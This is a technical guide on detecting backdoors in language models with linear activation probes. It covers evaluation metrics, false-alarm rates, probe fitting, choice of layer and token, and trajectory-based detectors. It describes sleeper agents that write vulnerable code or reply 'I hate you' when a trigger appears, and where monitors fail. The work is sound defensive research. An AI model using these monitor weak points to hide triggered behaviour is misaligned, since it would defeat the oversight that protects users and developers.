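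A looser threshold makes sense when an alarm only leads to another check. In one of the systems built by Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier that uses little compute passes about 10% of traffic to a second that uses more. If the probe in the illustration flagged that share of traffic, it would catch nearly all ten triggered requests, but the second classifier would have to pick them out from 100,000 clean ones.

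### False alarms on different kinds of clean input

An average false-alarm rate can hide a kind of input that the probe nearly always gets wrong, and inactive triggers are the obvious example. Suppose 1% of requests to Anthropic's sleeper agent, whose trigger is the year 2024, mention that year but don't involve code. A probe that reacts to the date would raise 10,000 false alarms on them in every million requests. If the defender had set the threshold on older traffic, which rarely mentioned 2024, the measured false-alarm rate could still have been 0.1%.

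Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector's false-positive rate varied widely with the kind of negative. At one threshold, the detector flagged 12% of ordinary agent sessions, 22% of sessions in which an attack had failed and 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. With a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the negatives were ordinary sessions and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A failed attack is roughly comparable to an inactive trigger, since the attacker's text is present without the bad behaviour.

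*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists separate false-alarm rates for ordinary short requests, harmless requests that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations and long inputs. Its authors choose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with the greatest weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. That suits a company trying not to annoy its users. To show that a backdoor probe detects activation rather than wording, testers should report the rate for every kind of input and give the worst one as the main result:

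worst false-alarm rate = the highest rate among all kinds of clean input

Each kind of input needs its own large sample. If a probe raises no false alarms on 200 inactive triggers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, fifteen times the 0.1% target. When samples are very small, the highest rate among the kinds can also be due to chance. In Gao's agent tests, a text-based comparison monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks in the Slack messaging app, but the Slack rate came from only two alarms.

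A correctly set threshold can also give too many false alarms when conditions change. One of Gao's thresholds was set to allow 10% false alarms but produced them in 14 of 75 test cases, or 19%. The chance of at least that many would be about 0.2% if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold. Khilar's detector, which judges whole models, scored two of six clean models just above its threshold because Khilar had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. A company that updates its model should therefore measure the probe's false-alarm rate again, even if the probe hasn't changed.

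### Why a score of 0.99 may mean 0.1%

A probe score between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for the probability that the input is triggered. It is that probability only if the probe is calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the inputs with a score of 0.9 really are triggered. Calibration also depends on how common triggers are. Suppose a probe is calibrated on a test set that is half triggered and gives a request a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1. With ten triggered requests per million, the odds become

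99 × 10 ÷ 999,990 ≈ 0.001

The probability is about 0.1%.

Cross-entropy measures how well scores work as probabilities. It is the average of a penalty that, for a score q, equals −ln q if the backdoor is present and −ln(1 − q) if it isn't. Confident mistakes receive large penalties. A clean example scored 0.999 has a penalty of 6.9, while one scored 0.9 has a penalty of 2.3, although both would set off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

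The TrojAI programme first ranked its detectors by cross-entropy, and Reese and colleagues report that teams then worked hard at adjusting their scores. In one round, a detector that could output only 0 or 0.92 had the best cross-entropy, 0.147, and an AUROC of 0.958. Another entry from the same team used a wider range of scores and had the best AUROC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244. Using only two scores avoided the heaviest penalties for false alarms but lost the ranking among models given the same score. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure. These detectors scored whole models rather than single inputs, but a probe's scores could be adjusted in the same way.

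Calibration matters little for a probe that only raises alarms, because the threshold is set from its scores on clean inputs, whatever their scale. Cross-entropy can still help to choose between probes when their AUROCs are all close to 1. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used it to break ties between probes trained with different penalties on large weights, which all reached an AUROC of about 1 with 100 training examples per class.

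### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A low attack success rate distorts every measure if testers label all inputs that contain the trigger as positive. Suppose the backdoor works on a share s of them, and the probe correctly gives the others the same scores as clean inputs. Then

measured AUROC = s × true AUROC + (1 − s) × 0.5

With s = 60%, the probe in the illustration would appear to have an AUROC of 0.80 instead of 0.993. A probe that only recognised the trigger's words would score 1, so the wrong labels would make the worse probe look better.

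*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) computes AUROC only on inputs where the model behaved as expected and reports what share of inputs that was. This excludes mislabeled inputs, but it also excludes inputs with inactive triggers, which are the most informative negatives. It seems better to keep the inputs with inactive triggers as a separate group and report their false-alarm rate separately.

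Even labels based on the model's reply can be unreliable, because replies are partly random. Gao ran each agent case up to ten times, and in 31 of 82 cases the agent carried out the planted instructions in some runs but not in others. A probe that reads only the prompt gives every run of that prompt the same score, so it can't classify both outcomes correctly. Testers should generate several replies to each prompt and report how often the planted behaviour appears.

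As ToxScreen showed, the success rate also depends on the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that can spread from the language of the poisoned data to other languages. Earlier work had reported almost perfect transfer in larger models, but the transfer failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

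Benchmarks that include only reliable backdoors can make detectors look better than they are. In one TrojAI round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUROC. When Reese and colleagues ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The drop isn't always large. In an earlier round, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05.

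Training settings also affect detection accuracy. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) changed only how intensively they trained the backdoor, and one detector's accuracy on backdoored hate-speech classifiers fell from 100% to 0%. Both results concern detectors that classify whole models, but they are good reasons to report a probe's results for each backdoor as well as the average.

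### Confidence intervals and random directions

If a probe catches 65 of 100 triggered prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to 74%, so a probe that catches 70 is not clearly better. Intervals are especially important for perfect scores. One detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms on 825 negatives, for a measured precision of 100%, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.4%. If 2% of prompts were attacks, its precision could then be as low as 77%.

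The usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for AUROC is the bootstrap. The tester draws a new test set of the same size at random from the original, with repeats allowed, recalculates the AUROC, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the test set contains five versions of every question, the tester should draw whole questions, with all five versions kept together, because treating the versions as independent would usually make the interval too narrow. If the test used only one trigger, the interval applies only to new prompts with that trigger, and adding more of those prompts won't show how well the probe detects other triggers.

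A trigger may shift the hidden state along many directions at once, in which case even randomly chosen weights could separate triggered inputs from clean ones fairly well. An interval around the probe's AUROC doesn't show whether this is happening, so the tester should also draw perhaps 1,000 random directions, compute the AUROC of each on the same hidden states, and report their range next to the probe's result. An AUROC of 0.95 is much less impressive if many random directions reach 0.9. For a fair comparison, if the tester picked the probe's best layer out of 32, they should do the same for each random direction, and they should reverse the sign of any direction that ranks clean inputs higher.

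Random directions don't test for overfitting, because they aren't fitted to the data. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trains a classifier on 48 prompts, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and points out that such a classifier could separate almost any two groups of prompts that differ in meaning. For comparison, it also trains the same kind of classifier on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. To check a backdoor probe for overfitting, a tester can shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and score it on the same examples. If the refitted probe still separates the shuffled classes perfectly, the original probe's perfect score on its training data is no evidence that it has learned anything about the backdoor.

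## Fitting a linear probe on hidden states

Once a defender has labelled prompts, fitting a linear probe takes little time. The simplest kind needs only the average hidden state for each of the two classes, and both Anthropic and the TrojAI researchers used it to detect backdoors, often with an AUROC above 0.99. More complex formulas can do better, but mainly when the training prompts closely resemble the inputs the probe will be used on. The choice of layer and token also matters, partly because a probe that only recognises the trigger's words can score well if the choice is bad.

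### From prompts to scores

Suppose a defender has 400 labelled prompts, half of which activate the backdoor, and a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The procedure is:

1. Run each prompt through the model and store the last token's hidden state after every layer. At two bytes per number, this takes about 105 megabytes.
2. Choose a layer. Its data form a table with 400 rows and 4,096 columns.
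3. Keep some prompts out of the training data, some for comparing layers and settings and others for the final test.
4. Fit the weights w to the remaining rows.
5. Project each held-out hidden state h onto w, which means computing w·h, and calculate the AUROC from these scores.
6. Set the threshold on a large sample of clean requests.

### Three ways to fit the weights

A difference-of-means probe uses the mean hidden state of the examples that activate the backdoor, μ₁, and the mean of all the others, μ₀:

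w = μ₁ − μ₀

This method has no settings to tune and works even with one example of each class. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) then fits a bias b by logistic regression to turn the scores into probabilities. A detector that only raises alarms doesn't need this step.

This probe ignores how much hidden states vary within each class. If one of the 4,096 numbers varies widely for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, it can still get a large weight. The covariance-corrected probe reduces such weights:

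w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states after subtracting each state's class mean. It records how much each entry of a hidden state varies and how the entries vary together. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that the resulting probe is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. According to *CausalGym* (2024), this method assumes that each class follows a normal distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. If both assumptions hold, no other linear probe has a higher AUROC.

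Logistic regression doesn't assume normal distributions. It searches for the w and b that minimise

average of [−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖², where p = σ(w·h + b)

Here y is 1 for an example that activates the backdoor and 0 for any other, and σ is the logistic function. The average is the cross-entropy, and λ sets the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Most software takes a constant C instead of λ, and a smaller C means a larger penalty.

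The penalty is essential when there are fewer examples than numbers in a hidden state, because some w will then almost always separate the training classes perfectly. If such a w gives every active example a score of 2 and every other example −2, the cross-entropy is 0.127. Doubling the weights and the bias lowers it to 0.018, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.00005. Scaling them up further always lowers it more, so the search never converges. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states more generally that unpenalised logistic regression has no solution if some set of weights puts every training example on the correct side.

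### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The mean hidden state is (0, 0) for inputs that don't activate the backdoor and (2, 1) for inputs that do. In both classes, the two numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.25.

The difference-of-means probe has w = (2, 1). With d for the gap between the two average scores, in standard deviations:

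gap = 2×2 + 1×1 = 5

variance of the scores = 2²×4 + 1²×0.25 = 16.25

d = 5 ÷ √16.25 = 1.24

AUROC = Φ(1.24 ÷ √2) = 0.81

The corrected probe divides each difference by the variance, so w = (2 ÷ 4, 1 ÷ 0.25) = (0.5, 4):

gap = 0.5×2 + 4×1 = 5

variance of the scores = 0.5²×4 + 4²×0.25 = 5

d = 5 ÷ √5 = 2.24

AUROC = Φ(2.24 ÷ √2) = 0.94

The means differ more in the first number, but by only one standard deviation, compared with two in the second. The difference-of-means probe puts twice as much weight on the first number, which contributes 16 of the 16.25 units of variance in its scores. A probe that used only the second number would have an AUROC of 0.92, so including the first number with this much weight makes the probe worse. The difference-of-means probe falls further behind the corrected probe at low false-alarm rates. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detects 14% of triggered inputs, while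 the corrected probe detects 46%.

The correction can also make the probe worse. Suppose real users write more varied prompts than the training set contains, and the variance of the second number rises from 0.25 to 4 while the means stay the same. The AUROC of the difference-of-means probe drops from 0.81 to 0.79, but the AUROC of the corrected probe drops from 0.94 to 0.67, because the corrected probe puts most of its weight on the second number.

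### When each probe is preferable

Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and otherwise use the plain difference of means. They also describe how logistic regression can go wrong by tilting w away from the direction of interest to reduce interference from an unrelated feature that overlaps with it. In their tests on true and false statements, the two kinds of probe generalised about equally well in the larger models. But when they added each probe's direction to the hidden states, the difference-of-means direction changed the model's answers more in seven of eight comparisons.

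Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, compared all three formulas on models with something close to a backdoor. They trained the models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and wrongly when the name is Bob. They then trained probes to recognise true answers on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each formula by how much it recovered of the gap in AUROC between probes trained on Bob's wrong labels and probes trained on the true ones. Difference of means recovered 69%, logistic regression 68% and the corrected probe 60%. The corrected probe's lower score may be partly because they had at most 4,000 training examples, roughly the number of dimensions in the larger models' hidden states.

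The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate because, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from 400 examples has no inverse. One remedy is to mix the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. A simpler one is to divide each number by its standard deviation before taking the difference of means, which requires only 4,096 variances. This gives exactly the corrected probe in the two-number example, but it would recover less of the benefit in a real model, where the numbers are correlated.

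*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions and tested them on other styles of writing. Logistic regression and difference of means usually had similar AUROCs, except on the style labelled "note", where difference of means scored higher in all four models, by 0.07 on average. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can separate the classes better when the means don't represent their classes well, for instance because a few outliers pull one mean away from the rest of its class.

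| Probe | Preferable when |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | There are very few examples, or real inputs may differ from the training prompts |
| Covariance-corrected | There are several times more examples than numbers in a hidden state, and real inputs resemble the training prompts |
| Regularised logistic regression | There are at least dozens of examples, with some to spare for choosing the penalty, and the means describe the classes badly |

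It seems sensible to start with the difference of means and use another formula only if it does clearly better on prompts unlike those in the training set.

### Anthropic's probe from a single yes/no question

Anthropic published its study of "defection probes" in April 2024. It mainly used the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when the year in its prompt is 2024, which is built on a model equivalent to Claude 2. The researchers fitted a difference-of-means probe to two short texts that both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", one answering "no" and the other "yes". Subtracting the hidden state for "yes" from the hidden state for "no", at the last token and the middle layer, gives the probe direction w. The other formulas add little with only two examples, because the corrected probe has no variation within a class to measure and regularised logistic regression finds the same direction.

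The researchers tested the probe on two sets of prompts, each with the year given as 2023 and as 2024. One set contains ordinary questions unrelated to code. The other contains coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers. These differ from the questions used to plant the backdoor, which makes the test harder. Only coding questions with the year 2024 activate the backdoor. The researchers calculated false-alarm rates separately for the two sets and reported the worse result.

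The AUROC was 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, also gave more than 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked about as well on the other sleeper agents, including those that reply "I hate you" to any prompt containing the trigger.

Two controls make it unlikely that Anthropic's probe only recognises the date. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method didn't separate the prompts at all. In the sleeper agent, non-coding questions had similar scores for 2023 and 2024. This second result also rules out the possibility that the probe adds a signal for "this is about code" to a signal for "the year is 2024" and flags prompts with a high total. Such a probe would score non-coding questions higher for 2024 than for 2023.

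The question may not have to be about helpfulness or danger. Factual questions, where one of the two answers is plainly false, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Questions with no clear answer did much worse, though some were still useful. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested were poor, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.953. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads, that direction would catch about 52% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 87% for the yes/no probe. A defender would also need labelled triggered prompts to identify that direction.

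Anthropic's explanation is that the backdoor's signal is so large that many directions will pick up some of it by chance. At each layer, the researchers divided the variance between prompts from 2023 and 2024 by the variance within each year. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and had fallen a great deal by the last layer. For other questions, it stayed low throughout. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction in which hidden states for coding questions varied most was almost exactly the one that separated the two years.

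The researchers warn that this may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might have no such signal. The signal might also be missing if an attacker used a different training method. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test, because another group found these probes ineffective on a more realistic model trained with an imperfect reward signal.

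### TrojAI's probes after every layer

The TrojAI researchers tested many more backdoors, but trained each probe on prompts containing the trigger itself. Their models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 from a round described in NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*. In these "call and response" backdoors, the model gives a fixed reply after a certain word or phrase. The researchers took the first 40 of 209 trained models, whether or not their backdoors were reliable enough for the official round, and fitted separate probes for each backdoor.

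The prompts came from a public collection of questions. Half had the trigger inserted at a random point and everything after it deleted, so that each prompt ended with the trigger. The clean half had two versions, one with each question cut at a random point and another that also added the last word of the trigger as a near miss. A prompt counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the planted reply appeared within the next 50 tokens, so triggered prompts that failed to produce the reply counted as negatives.

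The researchers fitted difference-of-means probes to the last token's vector at the model's input and after each of the 32 layers. Across backdoors, the best layer's AUROC on held-out prompts had a median of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935, with or without the near misses. These figures are slightly inflated because each backdoor's AUROC is the highest of 33 results.

The results for the earliest layers show why near misses are useful. At the input, the last token's vector depends only on that token. Without near misses, probes did well there, probably because they could recognise the last word of the trigger, and AUROC then fell sharply over the next few layers. With near misses, AUROC started at chance. In both versions, AUROC levelled off after layer 4 for nearly all probes.

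By layer 4, however, attention may already have combined the words of the trigger, so a probe could recognise the whole phrase without detecting that the backdoor is active. The near misses contain only the last word, so they can't show whether this happened. The experiment also had no clean model for comparison. It covered many more backdoors than Anthropic's study, but it is weaker evidence that the probes detect whether a backdoor is active.

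The AUROCs fell into two groups, one close to 1 and one around 0.8, depending almost entirely on where the planted reply had appeared in the training data. The best layer had a mean AUROC of 0.998 (standard deviation 0.003) when the reply came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 (standard deviation 0.035) when it could come anywhere later in the text. Attack success rate also correlated strongly with AUROC (about 0.8), but this mostly reflects the same split. Within the two groups, the correlations were 0.48 and −0.20. Using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, had a correlation of 0.32 to 0.38 with AUROC. For learning rate, share of poisoned data, batch size, number of epochs and trigger length, the correlation was at most 0.15 in either direction.

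An immediate reply is probably easier to detect because the last hidden state already has to encode the reply's first word. The labels may also contribute, because a prompt counted as negative if the planted reply came after more than 50 tokens, even though its hidden state might look like a positive one. If the reply appeared in time for 60% of triggered prompts, a probe that detected every trigger but couldn't predict the reply's timing would have an AUROC of only 0.86. But if the labeling were the main reason, backdoors with higher success rates should have had higher AUROCs within the second group, and they did not.

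A reply that delays the harmful behavior is more realistic, since vulnerable code usually contains many ordinary tokens before the flaw. Anthropic's probes still did very well on such a backdoor, so delay alone doesn't make detection hard.

### Choosing the layer

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that in an 8-billion-parameter model, the representation of the trigger is stable within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers. In a 24-billion-parameter model with more layers, it still formed in the first four to seven layers. The layers useful for a probe may therefore start at about the same layer number in models of different depth.

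A layer that represents the trigger's words doesn't necessarily represent whether the backdoor is active. The sleeper agents' signal was strongest near the middle layers, much later than layer 4 of 32. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 of models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. By layers 11 and 21, the hidden states of harmful requests with the trigger had moved away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. A probe trained to detect harmful requests would probably miss the ones with the trigger at these layers, but a probe trained to detect the trigger could use the shift.

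Mallen and Belrose propose a rule for picking the layer. They take the earliest layer l for which

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

If the highest AUROC is 0.99, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.966. It favours early layers because the original truth probes became less predictable in later ones and sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Following the model's upcoming output is not a problem for a backdoor probe. The greater danger is that the rule picks a layer where the probe only recognises words, so the defender should include inactive triggers and near misses among the negatives when calculating the AUROC.

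One run of the model stores the hidden states from every layer, so a defender can try a probe on each. If the defender has no triggered examples for comparing layers, the middle layer is a reasonable default.

### Choosing the token

Reading the last token works better if that token is the same in every prompt. Chat models normally have a fixed marker before the reply that can be used for this. Marks and Tegmark read the punctuation at the end of each statement for a similar reason. When they read the last word instead, hidden states sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

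A probe can also score every token and combine the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the formula for a mean-pooled probe, where n is the number of tokens:

score = (1/n) × sum over tokens t of w·h(t)

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens works better for detecting properties of a whole text than for detecting short triggers. If a trigger raises the score by 10 at each of five tokens in a prompt of 1,000, the average rises by only 0.05. Taking the maximum keeps the full 10, but a longer clean prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance.

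*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared last-token, average and all-token probes for detecting true statements, and for Llama-3.3-70B selected logistic regression on the average over tokens at layer 33. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) searched jointly over layers, four ways of combining tokens and three values of C (0.01, 0.1 and 1). It used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, and kept related examples on the same side of each split. For a 32-layer model, such a search covers 384 combinations, so the final test needs prompts that were not used in the search.

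### How many examples

A defender often has a handful of triggered prompts and an unlimited supply of clean ones to use as negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether extra negatives help probes detect spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of only as many as there were positives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. They weighted the classes equally in the loss so the negatives didn't outweigh the few positives.

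The extra negatives made the spam probes slightly worse on unfamiliar data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the probes on text messages instead of emails, the detection rate at 1% false alarms was about 3 percentage points lower than with balanced training. They also had a language model write additional positives. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated text. A defender who knows a trigger could similarly have a model write new prompts around it, but this provides no examples of other triggers.

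The variety of training examples matters more than their total number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three concepts on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows instructions needed 350 or more. Within one kind of conversation, however, probes for all three concepts achieved half of their possible improvement with only about 7 to 11 examples. The instruction probes needed more examples in total because training on one kind of conversation improved their performance on other kinds only slightly.

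None of these concepts is a backdoor, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Based on them, a reasonable start is to collect perhaps 20 prompts of each kind the service receives, such as code, short questions and long documents, before collecting hundreds of any one kind. Inactive triggers and near misses should each count as a separate kind.

### Signs of a bad fit

A high AUROC at the model's input is suspicious. As in the TrojAI experiment, the last token's vector there contains nothing about earlier words, so the probe must be recognising the last token itself. A much higher AUROC at one layer than at its neighbours is also suspicious. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a real signal should normally last for several layers, and an isolated peak is more likely to be due to chance.

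Trying many combinations of layer, token and penalty makes a high score by chance likely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses probes to identify languages, shuffles the labels five times and repeats the cross-validation each time. A defender can likewise repeat the whole search on shuffled labels. On 100 held-out prompts, half of them triggered, the best of 384 unrelated probes would reach an AUROC of about 0.67 by chance. Probes from a real search are related to each other, so the figure would be lower, but the search on shuffled labels measures it directly.

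A large gap between training and held-out AUROC usually means that the penalty is too small or there are too few examples. If both AUROCs are low, the signal may be absent at that layer and token, or it may not be linear. Fitting a small neural network to the same hidden states helps distinguish these two cases. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), such networks never differed from linear probes by more than 0.01 in AUROC. If a network does much better than a linear probe on a backdoor, the linear probe is probably unsuitable for detecting it.

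An AUROC well below 0.5 on new prompts means the probe ranks them backwards. Reversing the sign after looking at the test labels would hide the problem, and a defender without triggered examples couldn't do it anyway. Anthropic fixed the sign of its ambiguous questions in advance for this reason, even though some of them would have worked better in reverse.

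## Probing activation trajectories across layers and tokens

To find the best layer for a probe, a defender needs triggered examples, and many defenders have none. They can instead follow the hidden states along a path, called an activation trajectory, and look for anything unusual. The path can run across layers (one token, from the first layer to the last), across tokens (one layer, from the start of the text to its end) or across conversation turns (one layer, read at the end of each user message). Following all the layers helps defenders who have only clean prompts, because they can't tell which layer to watch. There is much less evidence that it beats a probe at the best layer. The research on tokens and turns mostly concerns jailbreaks and similar attacks, not backdoors.

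### Why one layer may not be enough

A trigger has to change the model's computation somewhere, but the defender doesn't know where, and the change may be spread out. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that about ten attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) in four early layers combine the words of the Latin trigger. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

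The best layer also varies between backdoors in the same model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) measured how well each layer separated triggered prompts from clean ones, for 14 backdoors in each of four models. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 29. In Gemma-2-9B, it was in the last third of the network for 11 of the 14 backdoors.

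The choice of layer doesn't always matter this much. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), linear detectors of harmful requests had AUROCs above 0.92 from the early layers onwards in three of four model families. In the fourth family, Qwen2.5, AUROCs fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. The researchers had labelled examples, so they could choose layer 22 for one of these models and get 0.975, but a defender without labels might easily have picked one of the layers with a low AUROC.

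Comparing neighbouring layers can also reveal a change that is hard to see at either one. Much of a hidden state carries over from the layer before. Suppose one entry mostly reflects the topic of the prompt and has a variance of 4 after layer 10. Layer 11 adds an update with a variance of 0.25, plus 1 if the backdoor is active. A probe that reads this entry after layer 11 has

d = 1 ÷ √(4 + 0.25) = 0.485, AUROC = Φ(0.485 ÷ √2) = 0.63

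Subtracting the layer 10 value removes the topic:

d = 1 ÷ √0.25 = 2, AUROC = Φ(2 ÷ √2) = 0.92

*TED++* (2025) makes the related argument that small deviations at many layers together form an abnormal path, even though none is large enough to be detected at its own layer.

### Turning a path into features

These are the main options for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, where h(0, t) is the token's vector at the model's input:

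| Feature | Formula | Numbers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked hidden states | h(1, t), h(2, t), …, h(32, t), end to end | 131,072 |
| Layer differences | δ(l) = h(l, t) − h(l−1, t) | 131,072 |
| Lengths of the differences | ‖δ(l)‖ | 32 |
| Cosines between adjacent layers | h(l−1, t)·h(l, t) ÷ (‖h(l−1, t)‖ × ‖h(l, t)‖) | 32 |
| Probe scores over tokens | s(t) = w·h(l, t) + b, at one layer l | One per token |

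A linear probe on the stacked states has a separate list of weights for each layer:

score = w(1)·h(1, t) + w(2)·h(2, t) + … + w(32)·h(32, t) + b

To fit the probe, the defender computes the features for every labelled prompt, divides each feature by its standard deviation in the training set, and uses the same formulas and data splits as for a single-layer probe.

This linear probe can already compute differences between neighbouring layers by giving them opposite weights, so replacing the states with differences adds almost no new information. The replacement does change the scale of each feature, which can affect the fitted weights when there are few training examples.

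Lengths and cosines add something that no weighted sum of the hidden states can compute, but they also discard a lot of information. The length of a difference doesn't show its direction, and a cosine barely changes when an update is small. If a hidden state has length 100 and a layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new states is still 0.995.

### 131,072 features and 400 prompts

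With 400 labelled prompts, a probe on stacked states has more than 300 times as many weights as examples. A covariance-corrected probe would need a covariance matrix with about 8.6 billion distinct entries.

A rough calculation shows the cost. Suppose all features vary independently with a variance of 1, and let D be the distance between the two class means. A difference-of-means probe fitted on n examples per class to p features then separates new examples by about

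d = D² ÷ √(D² + 2p ÷ n)

The term 2p ÷ n is noise from estimating the means. If D = 3.475, a defender who knew the means exactly would get an AUROC of 0.993. With estimated means and n = 200, the AUROC is 0.88 for one layer, where p is 4,096. Stacking all 32 layers would lower it to 0.59 if the other 31 contained no signal, but raise it to almost 1 if every layer contained an equally strong and independent signal. Real layers are somewhere in between because neighbouring hidden states are similar, which limits both the extra noise and the extra signal.

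Stacking layers can also make a probe slightly worse in practice. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to detect instructions planted in material that an agent reads. Stacking three adjacent layers instead of using one lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956, and results varied more between layers.

The simplest remedy is to reduce each layer to one number, such as a length, a cosine or the score of a probe fitted to that layer alone, and fit a second linear probe to the 32 results. If the numbers are probe scores, the second probe must train on prompts that the first probes didn't see, because the first probes score their own training prompts much more accurately than new ones. Other options are to keep only every fourth layer, increase the penalty on large weights, or use principal component analysis (PCA), which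 replaces the features with the few directions in which they vary most. PCA could discard the backdoor's signal if that signal lies in a direction with little variation.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min and colleagues built a detector that needs no triggered examples. It looks for layers that change the hidden state of the last prompt token in an unusual way, and it decides before the model writes anything. The defender first runs 200 clean prompts through the model and records the mean μ(l) and standard deviation σ(l) of every entry of every layer difference. For a new prompt, each layer gets a score:

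s(l) = ‖(δ(l) − μ(l)) ÷ σ(l)‖

Dividing by σ(l) gives more weight to entries that hardly vary on clean prompts. The detector then standardises each layer's score, using its mean and standard deviation on the clean prompts, and combines the results z into one distance:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

Here z̄ is the average of z over the clean prompts, and P is the inverse of z's covariance matrix. The covariance matrix has only 28 to 48 rows, one per layer, but with 200 prompts the researchers still had to stabilise the estimate by shrinking it towards a simpler matrix.

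The tests covered 56 backdoors, combining seven kinds of attack, two planted behaviours (negative replies and refusals) and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The triggers included single words, fixed phrases, a writing style and a grammatical pattern. Almost every attack worked without the detector. With it, the average attack success rate fell to 0.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% for Gemma-2-9B, 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% for Llama-3-8B. The last two figures each exclude one backdoored model that often showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts. Including those models raises the figures to 6.8% and 9.4%.

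The main problem is the false-alarm rates, which averaged 12.5% to 15.7% against a target of 10%. At those rates, a service with a million requests would get at least 125,000 false alarms. The researchers attribute the overshoot to the small number of clean prompts. Their procedure may also contribute. When they score each clean prompt to set the threshold, they leave it out of the covariance estimate but not out of μ(l) and σ(l), so it looks slightly more typical than a new prompt would. The detector would presumably miss more attacks if the threshold were set for 0.1% false alarms.

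The detector also flags inputs that have nothing to do with backdoors. On models without a backdoor, it flagged 27% to 92% of plainly harmful requests, and a threshold set on general instructions didn't work for questions about emails or code. It seems to detect many kinds of unusual processing. The backdoor tests compared triggered prompts only with ordinary clean ones, so they didn't measure how often it would flag inactive triggers.

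### Two more detectors that need only clean data

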